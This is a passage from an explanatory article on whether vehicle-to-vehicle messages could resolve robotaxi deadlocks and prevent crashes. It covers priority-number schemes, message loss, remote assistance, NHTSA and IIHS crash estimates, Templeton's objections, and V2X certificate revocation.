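Differences between makers ought to help resolve deadlocks. If one company's cars go with a probability of 0.9 and another's with 0.1, exactly one goes in 82 per cent of rounds. The symmetry explanation fits the Austin video poorly, because one of the two cars, a Waymo and a Cybercab, reportedly pushed forward while the other backed up. That should have resolved the deadlock if there was enough space. The third assumption, that a car which goes alone can get clear, is more likely to have failed. With parked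 cars on both sides and a third robotaxi in the way, the Cybercab may have had nowhere to go.

### Priority numbers

When symmetry causes the deadlock, one exchange of messages can break it. Each car broadcasts a random number, and the car with the highest number goes first. At ten broadcasts a second, this takes about a tenth of a second. With 16-bit numbers, two cars draw the same number once in 65,536 attempts on average, in which case they draw again. With three cars, at least two draw the same number about once in 22,000 attempts. Unlike the coin tosses, a single draw also puts all three cars in order, so the last two need no further rounds.

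All makers have to agree on the same rule beforehand. If one car gives priority to the lowest number and another to the highest, both will go or both will wait. A maker could program its cars to draw high numbers every time, although regulators could easily spot this in a fleet's logs.

A priority number determines which car goes first, but it does not ensure that the others can get out of the way. In the November standoff, the Waymo in front might have drawn the highest number and still had to wait for a Cybercab that could not reverse. Cars in that position have to share information about the space behind them, or negotiate a joint manoeuvre using requested trajectories.

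### Two cars that both yield

A status code such as "I yield" can keep a deadlock going. If cautious software in both cars sends "I yield" and waits whenever another car is in the way, each car receives accurate information about the other, but neither moves.

If the designers add a rule that a car goes when it receives "I yield", both cars go, because each has received the code from the other. They detect each other, brake and send "I yield" again. The cars remain deadlocked, now starting and braking repeatedly, because each still responds in the same way as the other.

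Random choice would resolve the deadlock. If each car chose at random between "I yield" and "I go" ten times a second, and neither moved until the codes differed, two cars would need 0.2 seconds on average. The codes work because they make each round much shorter and neither car moves when a round fails. A tie-breaking rule also works. If both cars send "I yield", the one with the higher temporary ID goes, which makes the ID a priority number.

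### The lost acknowledgement

All of this assumes that messages arrive. Suppose car A sends car B "you go first", and B replies "understood". If the reply gets lost, A has no confirmation that B received the offer. Even if the reply arrives, B has no confirmation that it did. A would have to acknowledge the reply, and would then have no confirmation that B received the acknowledgement.

If any message can be lost, the cars cannot become certain that they agree, however many replies they exchange. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The proof assumes that some procedure guarantees agreement whatever gets lost, and considers the version with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message cannot find out whether it arrived, so the sender must act the same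 way in either case. The receiver must then also act the same way in either case, or the two would disagree. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this version has the fewest messages. The cars can be certain of agreeing only on a decision that they could have reached without any messages.

Sending a message five times makes it unlikely that every copy will be lost. If one copy in ten is lost, and losses are independent, all five will be lost for one message in 100,000. But losses often come together, since a truck that blocks one copy will probably block the next.

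The cars need a procedure in which a lost message leads to waiting. Suppose car A sends "I will hold here until 14:05:20". Car B may go only if it has received this promise and can be clear by that time. If the promise gets lost, both cars wait and A offers again. If it arrives but B's reply gets lost, A still holds, so B can pass safely. The procedure works even though A never learns for certain whether B received the promise. However, A sometimes wastes time holding for a car that never comes.

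Priority numbers need the same default. If cars A, B and C draw 12, 30 and 51, and a parked van blocks C's signal to B, then B and C will both calculate that they have the highest number, though only C does. Both will start if they are allowed to act on the numbers they have received. If each car instead needs a promise to hold from every other car in the street, C can go once A and B have answered, but B has to wait because it never receives a promise from C. B might not know that C is there, however, so both cars must still be ready to brake for anything their sensors detect.

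Waiting by default is safe, but the deadlock can return if the radio stays blocked. After a few failed exchanges, the cars need another way to resolve it, such as random waiting times or a human operator.

### Right-of-way rules and better prediction

If every maker programs in the same priority rule, cars can break the symmetry of a deadlock without a radio. Some such rules already exist. Under California's vehicle code, when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for both, the one going downhill must give way and, if necessary, back up. On a flat street, makers could agree that the car with a compass heading of at least 0 but less than 180 degrees goes first. Opposite headings differ by 180 degrees, so exactly one car qualifies. On a street that runs almost due north, a small measurement error could give both cars priority or neither, but using the street's direction from a shared map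 would prevent this.

For two driverless cars that meet head-on, the compass rule would work as well as priority numbers and cost almost nothing. However, a human driver wouldn't know the rule, so each car must recognise that the other is driverless. Under the familiar rule of giving way to the right, if four cars reach a crossroads together, each has to wait for the one on its right and none can move. Rules like these also don't help when the car that has to give way cannot back up.

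Driverless cars can also block a street by applying a traffic rule rigidly. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in a traffic lane, and the Waymos would not cross a double solid line to pass it. Messages among the 23 would have made no difference, since the same rule was holding all of them back.

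A company can introduce better prediction on its own. Herger notes that robotaxis trained to cope with human drivers now meet other robotaxis, whose odd behaviour differs from that of humans. Software that had learned how a Zoox usually reacts in a narrow street could plan around that reaction. However, the symmetry returns when two cars predict each other equally well. Both may go because each predicts that the other will yield, or both may yield because each predicts that the other will go. Edging forward to test the other car's reaction helps only if the other car isn't doing the same.

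A standoff in San Francisco in December 2025 suggests that common software is not enough to prevent deadlocks. Three Waymos got stuck on what InsideEVs describes as a steep, narrow residential street. All three ran Waymo's software, so the company could have given them any tie-breaking rule it liked. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the blockage ended only after a Waymo employee arrived. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes Ahmed Banafa, a technology specialist, who thought that each car's independent caution had confused the others. But IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a video in which the front fenders of two of the cars appear to touch. If they did, the cars may have stopped mainly because of the contact, not because they were yielding.

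### Remote operators and company servers

Robotaxi companies already have operators who can help a stuck car. An operator may notice something the software missed, such as a driveway to reverse into. But if Waymo's operator and Tesla's each tell their own car to wait, or each tell it to go, the deadlock continues, and each attempt to break it takes longer than it would with software alone. To prevent this, the operators would need to talk to each other.

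Capacity is the other difficulty, as a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

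Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymos operating in the affected area logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the others, which numbered fewer than 64. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that the cars may not always have needed an operator's help.

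In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the jams show some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith also speculates that the cars may have rejected their operators' advice. The engineering professor Missy Cummings told Insurance Journal that the San Francisco outage highlighted the need to regulate remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Operators also make mistakes. According to Audacy, a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus, reportedly on a remote assistant's instructions.

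Links between company servers look more promising for resolving deadlocks than for other manoeuvres. Häfner and colleagues doubted that a chain of servers could negotiate a manoeuvre in less than a second, but stationary cars can wait five seconds. Each company already tracks its own fleet, so if a Waymo and a Zoox had faced each other for, say, ten seconds, their servers could compare positions, work out which car had room behind it and tell that car to reverse.

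All three cars in the San Francisco standoff were in contact with the same company and still needed a technician. A server link helps only if the server runs software that plans for several cars at once. The link also depends on the mobile network, and a central fault can affect a whole fleet. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze simultaneously in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Whatever caused that failure, cars that rely on a server to leave a deadlock should also have a way to leave it without one.

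Another option is to send fewer cars down the same street. After its robotaxis jammed a crowded part of Austin in 2023, Cruise told Electrek (2023) that serving a wider area would spread its vehicles out more.

### Delay, blocked ambulances and crashes

Deadlocks usually cause delay. The 1,593 stops during the San Francisco power cut total at least 53 hours, not counting delays to the drivers behind, although many of those stops were not deadlocks between cars. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light. It made little difference to her whether the Waymos were waiting for each other or for an operator.

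On 1 March 2026, a Waymo making a U-turn in Austin stopped sideways across the street, blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that Waymo and emergency officials confirmed the blockage. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video, scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in and took manual control after nearly a minute. Other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, and ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) reports that a responder did not believe the delay had affected any patient. City officials later said up to five Waymos had blocked responders that night, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database.

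This was a conflict between a robotaxi and an emergency, with no second driverless car involved. The same is true of an October 2025 incident that a fire official described to The Austin Chronicle, in which a Waymo backed over a fire hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Priority numbers would not have helped in either case. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that NHTSA found a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with first responders. Most of the remedy lies in how a single car responds to sirens, hoses and police officers, but a deadlock between two robotaxis in a narrow street would also block an ambulance.

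Deadlocks are much weaker evidence about crashes. Cars in a deadlock are stationary or creeping, and they are often stuck because their software avoids even small risks. In the coin-toss model, caution can lengthen deadlocks while reducing close encounters. The expected number of times that both cars start together before one gets through is *q*²/*p*, or *q*/(2(1 − *q*)). At *q* = ½ this is 0.5. At *q* = 0.1 it is about 0.06, roughly a ninth of that, but the cars take 5.6 rounds instead of 2. A company that made its cars bolder to avoid embarrassing videos of deadlocks could therefore increase the number of close encounters.

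The videos also cannot give a rate even for deadlocks, because people film three robotaxis stuck in a street but not the thousands that pass each other without trouble. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) summarises an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers in four cities, including San Francisco and Austin.

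## Whether vehicle-to-vehicle messages would prevent crashes

The argument that messages would also prevent crashes in moving traffic has five premises:

1. Some hazards are hidden from a car's own sensors.
2. The hidden vehicle has a working V2V radio.
3. Its message arrives early enough.
4. The car that receives the message responds well.
5. The crashes that messages prevent outnumber those they cause.

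A message can prevent a crash only if the first four conditions all hold in the same encounter. If each held half the time, independently of the others, all four would hold in one encounter in sixteen. Critics of V2V accept that hidden hazards exist, but they doubt that many remain for a car with good sensors and cautious software, or that enough other vehicles will carry radios soon.

### A car behind a building

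Suppose an automated car approaches a crossroads at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) with a green light. A building on the corner hides the side road until the car is 20 metres from the point where the two paths cross. Another car on the side road is about to run the red light. The automated car needs 0.3 seconds to detect it and start braking, and then slows at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

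*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres

The automated car needs about 3 metres more than it has to stop, so it reaches the crossing point at roughly 6 metres per second. It could have stopped if a message from the hidden car had arrived at least 0.22 seconds before its sensors could detect that car. At ten Basic Safety Messages (BSMs) a second, two would normally arrive in that time. A European car at a steady 15 metres per second sends only three or four Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs) a second, so none might arrive. But if the radio signal gets round the building when the automated car is still 60 metres away, the car has more than two seconds to spare and can still stop in time if a few messages are lost.

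The car could also have slowed down before the corner. With a 20-metre view, it can stop from any speed up to 13.8 metres per second, which is only 1.2 metres per second below its approach speed. The last column of the table assumes that the car brakes and accelerates at a gentle 2 metres per second squared.

| Side road comes into view at | Highest speed from which the car can stop | Speed at the crossing point after approaching at 15 m/s | Time lost by slowing down |
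|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 13.8 m/s | 6.2 m/s | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 metres | 9.3 m/s | 12.6 m/s | 1.1 seconds |
| 5 metres | 6.2 m/s | 14.8 m/s | 2.6 seconds |

When the car has a 20-metre view, slowing down adds almost no delay and works whether or not the hidden car has a radio. If the view is only 5 metres, the car would have to slow to a cyclist's pace at every green light beside a tall building, which passengers and the drivers behind would hardly tolerate. Messages are therefore most useful where the view is short and the car has priority.

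Vehicle-to-vehicle messages can only be a reason for more caution. If no message arrives, a side road may be empty, or the car on it may have no radio. An automated car that normally slows down for a blind corner can't safely skip slowing down because it has received no message.

### Position errors and the right response

The receiving car also has to work out whether the two cars will collide. If both are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide and travel at 15 metres per second, each takes 0.47 seconds to clear the other's path. They collide only if they arrive less than 0.47 seconds apart. An error of 3 metres in the hidden car's reported position shifts its estimated arrival by 0.2 seconds, which can make the receiving car predict a crash when the cars would narrowly miss, or a miss when they would crash.

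In its 2017 proposal, NHTSA noted that GPS was considered accurate enough for warnings but not for automatic braking. It also listed places where GPS works poorly, such as tunnels, heavy foliage and dense city streets. Buildings also hide side roads on dense city streets. An automated car usually locates itself more precisely with sensors and a detailed map, but this does not correct errors in the positions other cars send.

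Braking gently in response to a message avoids much of the difficulty. If the message arrives 60 metres before the crossing point, the car can slow to 13.8 metres per second by the time the side road comes into view, braking at only 0.4 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. The car's own sensors can then confirm the hazard while there is still room to stop. If the reported position was wrong, the car has lost a fraction of a second.

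### The American estimates

Crash statistics show how many vehicles collide at junctions, but not how often something blocked a driver's view. NHTSA counted an average of 5.5 million police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2010 to 2013, including about 3.4 million between light vehicles (cars, vans and light trucks).

| Crashes between light vehicles | Crashes a year | Deaths a year | V2V warning function |
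|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,488,000 | 562 | Forward Collision Warning |
| Crossing or turning into another vehicle's path | 771,000 | 1,871 | Intersection Movement Assist |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 299,000 | 613 | Left Turn Assist |
| Changing lane or merging | 475,000 | 397 | Blind Spot/Lane Change Warning |
| Other | 379,000 | 3,882 | None included in the estimates |

NHTSA based its benefit estimates on only two V2V functions, Intersection Movement Assist and Left Turn Assist, because it believed on-board sensors could not prevent the crashes these two address. In a 2014 report on the readiness of V2V, it estimated that the two could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save up to 1,083 lives a year. The 2017 proposal estimated that they would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year once the technology had spread through the light-vehicle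 fleet. NHTSA expected that spread to take 30 years, with very small benefits in the first few.

If the number of crashes stayed at its 2010–2013 level, the 2017 estimate would mean preventing 40 to 56 per cent of the two types of junction crash and 3 to 4 per cent of annual deaths on American roads. Elsewhere in the proposal, NHTSA cites earlier research suggesting that V2V could avoid or mitigate 80 per cent of crashes with unimpaired drivers. In the same passage, it models reductions of 5, 10 and 15 per cent by 2035, and it does not treat the 80 per cent figure as a forecast.

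Both sets of estimates assume that the car only warns a human driver, who has to notice the warning, believe it and brake in time. The 2017 estimate also assumes that manufacturers add the two functions voluntarily, about as fast as they adopted earlier safety technology. In the prototypes, Left Turn Assist worked only if the driver had switched on the turn signal, and many drivers in dedicated turning lanes do not signal.

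The estimates would probably be too high for automated cars. Many junction crashes happen because a driver fails to look, misjudges a gap or runs a light, with the other vehicle in plain view. An automated car that monitors all directions does not need a message about a vehicle it can detect. It also reacts faster. At 15 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 41 metres to stop, while the automated car needs 23. If the side road comes into view 30 metres away, a warning could prevent the driver's crash, but the automated car would stop in time without one.

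NHTSA also compared V2V with much simpler sensors than those on a robotaxi. The radars it described had a field of view between 18 and 56 degrees, too narrow to cover a side road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warned NHTSA that on-board sensors might improve while V2V was spreading, which would make V2V's added benefit hard to quantify. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, complained that NHTSA had not adequately considered how V2V would interact with automation.

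Automated cars do not ignore warnings, and they brake more than a second sooner than human drivers, so a message about a vehicle that really is hidden should help them more often than it helps a person. The American figures do not show how many vehicles are hidden in this way.

### The Ann Arbor trial

The largest early test of V2V on public roads took place in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from August 2012 to February 2014. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute ran it for the US Department of Transportation, with about 2,800 cars, trucks and transit vehicles. Some had built-in systems or add-on devices that could warn the driver. Others had a simpler transmitter that only sent their position and heading to equipped vehicles nearby.

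The devices communicated successfully, and drivers received warnings in the dangerous situations the system was designed for. At first they also received many unnecessary warnings. For example, Intersection Movement Assist reacted to cars on cloverleaf ramps and overpasses as if they were about to cross the driver's path. The manufacturers greatly reduced these false warnings by adjusting their software. Such errors matter more for automated cars, which could cause a crash by braking for a car on a bridge, whereas a driver can ignore the warning.

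NHTSA describes the trial as a test of whether the system worked, not necessarily of how well. It was far too small to show a change in the crash rate. Suppose each vehicle drove 18,000 miles during the trial, or about 50 million miles in total. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and at the national crash rate, vehicles covering 50 million miles would collide with another light vehicle about 115 times. If one in ten of the other vehicles also belonged to the trial, about six of those crashes would be between two equipped vehicles, and perhaps two would be of the junction types in NHTSA's estimates. If the system had prevented one of those two, it would have been impossible to distinguish the effect from luck.

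Even one in ten may be too high, although the trial's design raised the odds. Templeton (2013) notes in *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)* that the participants worked in the same area and so had a decent chance of meeting, especially at rush hour. Drivers who bought the same equipment in an ordinary city would have met other equipped cars much less often.

### Experiments with automated vehicles

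Experiments on shared perception are more relevant to whether messages would prevent crashes, but many only measure how many objects the software detects in recorded data. A car may detect more objects and still drive no better. Hu and colleagues therefore ask what evidence shows that shared information changes planning, control, safety monitoring or fallback behaviour. The most useful experiments let a simulated car drive and count how often it fails.

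*Coopernaut*, a 2022 study by Jiaxun Cui and colleagues, tested situations much like the blind junction. In a driving simulator, a car had to overtake a truck, turn left with its view blocked, and cross a junction as another vehicle ran a red light. Nearby cars sent it compressed data from their lidars. Sharing this data improved the average success rate by 40 per cent compared with a car that used only its own sensors.

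CoDriving, which Genjia Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, shares selected sensor information between cars and roadside units in a simulated city. It hit pedestrians 53.5 per cent less often than the best earlier system that learned the whole driving task from data. This is one of the few results that measure collisions directly. But the two systems also differ in design, so the messages may account for only part of the improvement.

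In 2025, Changxing Liu and colleagues tested intent sharing with CoLMDriver, a system in which simulated cars negotiate through a language model. Across ten kinds of difficult interaction, such as merging and crossing, its success rate was 11 per cent higher than earlier methods' rates.

These results support the premise that an automated car can respond well to a message. They don't show how much safer messages would make the car overall, because the researchers chose situations in which a car without messages would struggle. If hidden hazards caused 10 per cent of an automated car's crashes and messages prevented half of those, the total would fall by 5 per cent. Researchers can use simulators to estimate the share of hidden-hazard crashes that messages would prevent, but they need records from real roads to find out what share of all crashes hidden hazards cause.

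Sharing raw sensor data also has a practical drawback at blind corners. Mollah, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *mmWave Enabled Connected Autonomous Vehicles* that it requires very high-frequency radio, which can carry the data but is easily blocked by vehicles, people, buildings and trees. However, they cite measurements in which such links worked over 100 to 200 metres even without a clear line of sight.

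### How often both vehicles have a radio

If a share *p* of all vehicles carries V2V equipment and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in an encounter are equipped is *p*². Messages could therefore help in 1 per cent of encounters when 10 per cent of vehicles are equipped, and in 49 per cent when 70 per cent are equipped. ITS America, an industry association, used the same rule in a comment to NHTSA, according to ITS Digest's *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication*.

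Messages can help only when both vehicles in an encounter are equipped, so the share of encounters covered is the square of the share of vehicles equipped. Coverage therefore grows slowly at first. Raising the share of equipped vehicles from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.21 percentage points to the encounters covered, while raising it from 70 to 71 per cent adds 1.41. Templeton gave the example of 2.5 million equipped cars in the United States, or one in a hundred. Messages could then help in one encounter in 10,000, which Templeton called "close to valueless as a collision reducer".

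Collective perception loosens this limit, because the hidden road user does not need a radio. Suppose three other vehicles near the junction have a clear view of the hidden one. The approaching car gets a warning if it has a radio itself and if at least one of the other four, the hidden vehicle or an observer, has one too. The chance of this is

*p*[1 − (1 − *p*)⁴]

A hidden pedestrian without a radio depends on the three observers alone, so the 4 becomes a 3.

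| Share of vehicles equipped | Hidden vehicle must send its own message | Three observers can also report it | Hidden pedestrian, three observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 9% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| 70% | 49% | 69% | 68% |

With enough observers, the chance approaches *p*, since the only remaining uncertainty is whether the receiving car has a radio. A roadside camera with a transmitter would have the same effect at its junction. But observers also need sensors good enough to detect other road users, which most cars with a V2V radio may not have. At a quiet junction late at night, there may be no observers.

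Companies also concentrate robotaxis in certain districts, so the vehicles meet each other more often than they would if spread evenly across the city. If all the equipped vehicles stay within a part of the city that has a fraction *f* of the traffic, their share there rises to *p*/*f*. The proportion of the whole city's encounters that involve two of them is then *f* × (*p*/*f*)² = *p*²/*f*. For example, if 2 per cent of a city's vehicles have radios and they all stay within a fifth of its traffic, one in ten vehicles there has a radio, and messages cover 0.2 per cent of the city's encounters instead of 0.04 per cent.

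That is a fivefold increase, but it mostly covers encounters between two robotaxis. These are likely to be among the safer encounters, since neither car has a driver who is drunk, distracted or in a hurry. If the main danger to a robotaxi comes from human drivers, radios in human-driven cars matter most.

### Templeton's redundancy objection

The best-known argument that self-driving cars have little use for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages is in *Will robocars use V2V at all?* (Robohub, 2015) by Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars. He argued that a self-driving car will always share the road with vehicles, people and objects that have no radio, so it must detect everything around it with its own sensors. Once it can do that, a message helps only with a vehicle that the sensors cannot detect, such as one coming round a blind corner or braking hard while hidden by a truck. Templeton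 accepted that such messages would be nice to have, but argued that crashes with hidden vehicles are very rare and that most other cars would lack radios for years.

Templeton (2017) argues in *The DSRC/V2V/Connected Car Emperor has no clothes* that designers need to rely on equipment that they have built and tested themselves and that always works. They can choose a lidar, measure its faults and replace it with a better one, but they have no such control over the radio in somebody else's car. They therefore cannot count on that radio when they argue that their own car is safe.

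Templeton also argued that other measures would protect people sooner. A camera at a junction could detect a car running a red light and turn the signal red in every direction, which would help every road user from the day it was installed. The United States has more than 500,000 junctions with signals, but according to Templeton, fairly few have both blind corners and a history of fatal crashes. A report of a stalled car sent over the mobile network would reach approaching drivers within a second or two, which is soon enough for nearly everyone except those already close behind.

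A reader replied to the 2017 article with two examples of hazards that no lidar, radar or camera could detect: a car stalled on the inside of a fast blind curve, and an emergency vehicle speeding through a junction full of large trucks. The reader estimated that a transmitter would cost $20 per car and, with crashes costing Americans about $1 trillion a year, would pay for itself by preventing one crash in 5,000. Templeton answered that every car would need a transmitter before the benefit appeared, so the first buyers would get almost nothing for their money.

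Templeton's premise is sound, since a car that slows down for a blind junction can stop without any message. But this doesn't show that messages add little, because a car can meet a high standard of safety and still have some crashes, and messages might prevent some of those. Slowing down also doesn't protect a car that is already in the middle of a junction when someone runs a red light and hits its side.

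Templeton did see some benefit in V2V. In 2013 he estimated that it might save as many as 2,000 lives a year if it eventually prevented every crash at a blind junction, a higher figure than NHTSA's own. He also thought there was a better case for communication between self-driving cars, because their sensors let them report hazards that an ordinary car's radio cannot. They could also coordinate their movements. For example, a car that has to swerve could signal the car beside it to make room.

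### The crashes that Waymo still has

Waymo's record gives an idea of how many crashes remain for messages to prevent. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and the humans about 222 billion. The study mentions no V2V link between Waymo's cars and the human-driven vehicles around them.

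The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the share of crashes that people don't report at around half. The three researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against Waymo. In total, they kept 159 of 736 incidents involving automated cars from all companies, and 64 of the 159 involved a driverless Waymo.

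| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Side-impact and angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Hit from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Ran into one other vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower |

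The overall result is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. The reduction varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, and Austin had too few crashes for a useful comparison. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, but nearly half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. The comparison excluded motorways but could not otherwise match the roads exactly. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes.

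Templeton can cite these figures as evidence that a car relying on its own sensors can be much safer than human drivers. Supporters of V2V can reply that 23 side-impact and angle crashes remained, the largest group in the table, and that a hidden vehicle would cause this kind of crash. Teoh and colleagues did not record whether anything had blocked the Waymo's view, so anywhere from none to all 23 of these crashes could have involved a hidden hazard.

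Messages could reduce Waymo's crash rate by at most 36 per cent, from 1.28 to 0.82 per million miles, if all 23 crashes involved a hidden vehicle, every one of those vehicles had a radio, and messages prevented every crash. If only one in ten of the other vehicles had a radio, the rate would fall to 1.23. For human drivers, preventing 40 to 56 per cent of side-impact and angle crashes, as NHTSA's estimate implies for similar types, would avoid 0.47 to 0.66 crashes per million miles. V2V would therefore probably prevent more crashes per mile driven by a person than per mile driven by a Waymo.

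Waymo's own figures for injury crashes suggest an even smaller remainder at intersections, with 10 crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had about 262 over the same distance. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from an expected 102 to 57, and made up about half of the remaining injury crashes.

### Sending may matter more than receiving

In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was probably not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and it was stationary just before impact in 28. A stationary car can do little with an incoming message, because it would have to recognise the danger and find somewhere to go within a second or two. But its own broadcast could warn the driver about to hit it, or trigger the other car's automatic brakes.

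This suggests a different use for V2V from the blind-junction example. A robotaxi that brakes for a pedestrian could alert the cars behind it. Emergency Electronic Brake Light, a function in the Ann Arbor trial, gives drivers this kind of warning. NHTSA left it out of the benefit estimates because it is only advisory, so it is hard to credit with preventing a particular crash.

Templeton's objection is much weaker here, because a car that only transmits does not depend on anyone else's equipment for its own safety. Templeton also expected self-driving cars to broadcast their data even if they ignored what others sent. The benefit still depends on the other car having a receiver and its driver reacting in time. In many rear-end crashes, the following driver could have seen the brake lights but wasn't looking, so an audible warning from an ordinary forward radar might work just as well.

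### Crashes that messages might cause

A car that acts on messages will sometimes brake unnecessarily, which may be due to a position error, a vehicle on a bridge overhead, or a false or faulty message. Each time it brakes hard, it risks being hit from behind, which is already one of the most common types of Waymo crash.

Suppose that messages prevented 0.1 crashes per million miles, a little over a fifth of Waymo's side-impact and angle crashes, and that one in every thousand unnecessary hard brakings led to a rear-end crash. If messages caused a car to brake hard unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times per million miles, the added rear-end crashes would cancel the benefit.

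## When a vehicle may act on what another tells it

A car that brakes or pulls out because of a message depends on a stranger in three ways:

- An authorised device must have sent the message.
- The content must be true.
- The sender must do what it has announced.

Engineers have a good method for identifying authorised devices, but checking whether a message is true is much harder, and no method can guarantee that a sender will keep to its plan. How far a car may rely on a message therefore depends largely on what happens if the message is wrong.

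### How a signature identifies an authorised device

Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the certificate system designed for American cars. Each car has pairs of linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps in secure hardware, and a public key, which anyone may have. A certificate is a short file in which an authority vouches that a public key belongs to an approved device. Signing and checking a message takes four steps:

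1. The sending car calculates a hash, a short digest of the message and the certificate together, and signs it with the private key.
2. It broadcasts the message and the signature, and attaches the certificate to some or all of its messages.
3. The receiving car checks that the certificate has not expired, that it traces back to an authority the car trusts, and that nobody has revoked it.
4. The receiving car uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed even one bit of the message, the check fails.

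If a car used a single permanent certificate, anyone with receivers in several places could follow it around a city. Cars therefore use certificates that contain no real-world identity, and change them often, for example every five minutes. In the Ann Arbor trial, each certificate was valid for one five-minute period, so a car needed 105,120 a year. Most would go unused, because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues instead propose giving each car at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week. For 300 million vehicles, that is still about 300 billion certificates a year.

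A valid signature shows that an approved device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the content can still be false. For example, a car with a broken speed sensor will send the wrong speed with a valid signature.

### Revoking a car's certificates

If a car keeps sending false messages, the authorities can revoke its certificates. Listing every certificate separately would make the revocation list far too long, so the American design uses a shortcut. Two separate organisations, the linkage authorities, each assign the car a secret number called a seed. Each derives next week's seed from this week's with a hash function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Leaving out some identifiers, the rule is

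*s*(*i* + 1) = *H*(*s*(*i*))

Certificate number *j* in week *i* then contains the value

*L*(*i*, *j*) = *F*(*s*₁(*i*), *j*) ⊕ *F*(*s*₂(*i*), *j*)

where *F* is based on encryption, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two authorities' seeds, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Revocation works as follows:

1. Cars that receive suspicious messages report them to a central misbehaviour authority.
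2. The authority asks the certificate issuer and one linkage authority whether several reports concern the same device.
3. If it confirms the misbehaviour, it publishes the car's two seeds for the current week, and the system stops issuing certificates to the car.
4. Other cars use the seeds to calculate *L* for all the car's current and future certificates, and reject any message that comes with one of them.

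A single pair of seeds is enough to revoke a car's three-year supply of 3,120 certificates. Nobody can run *H* backwards, so the seeds do not reveal the certificates the car used in earlier weeks, and its past journeys stay private.

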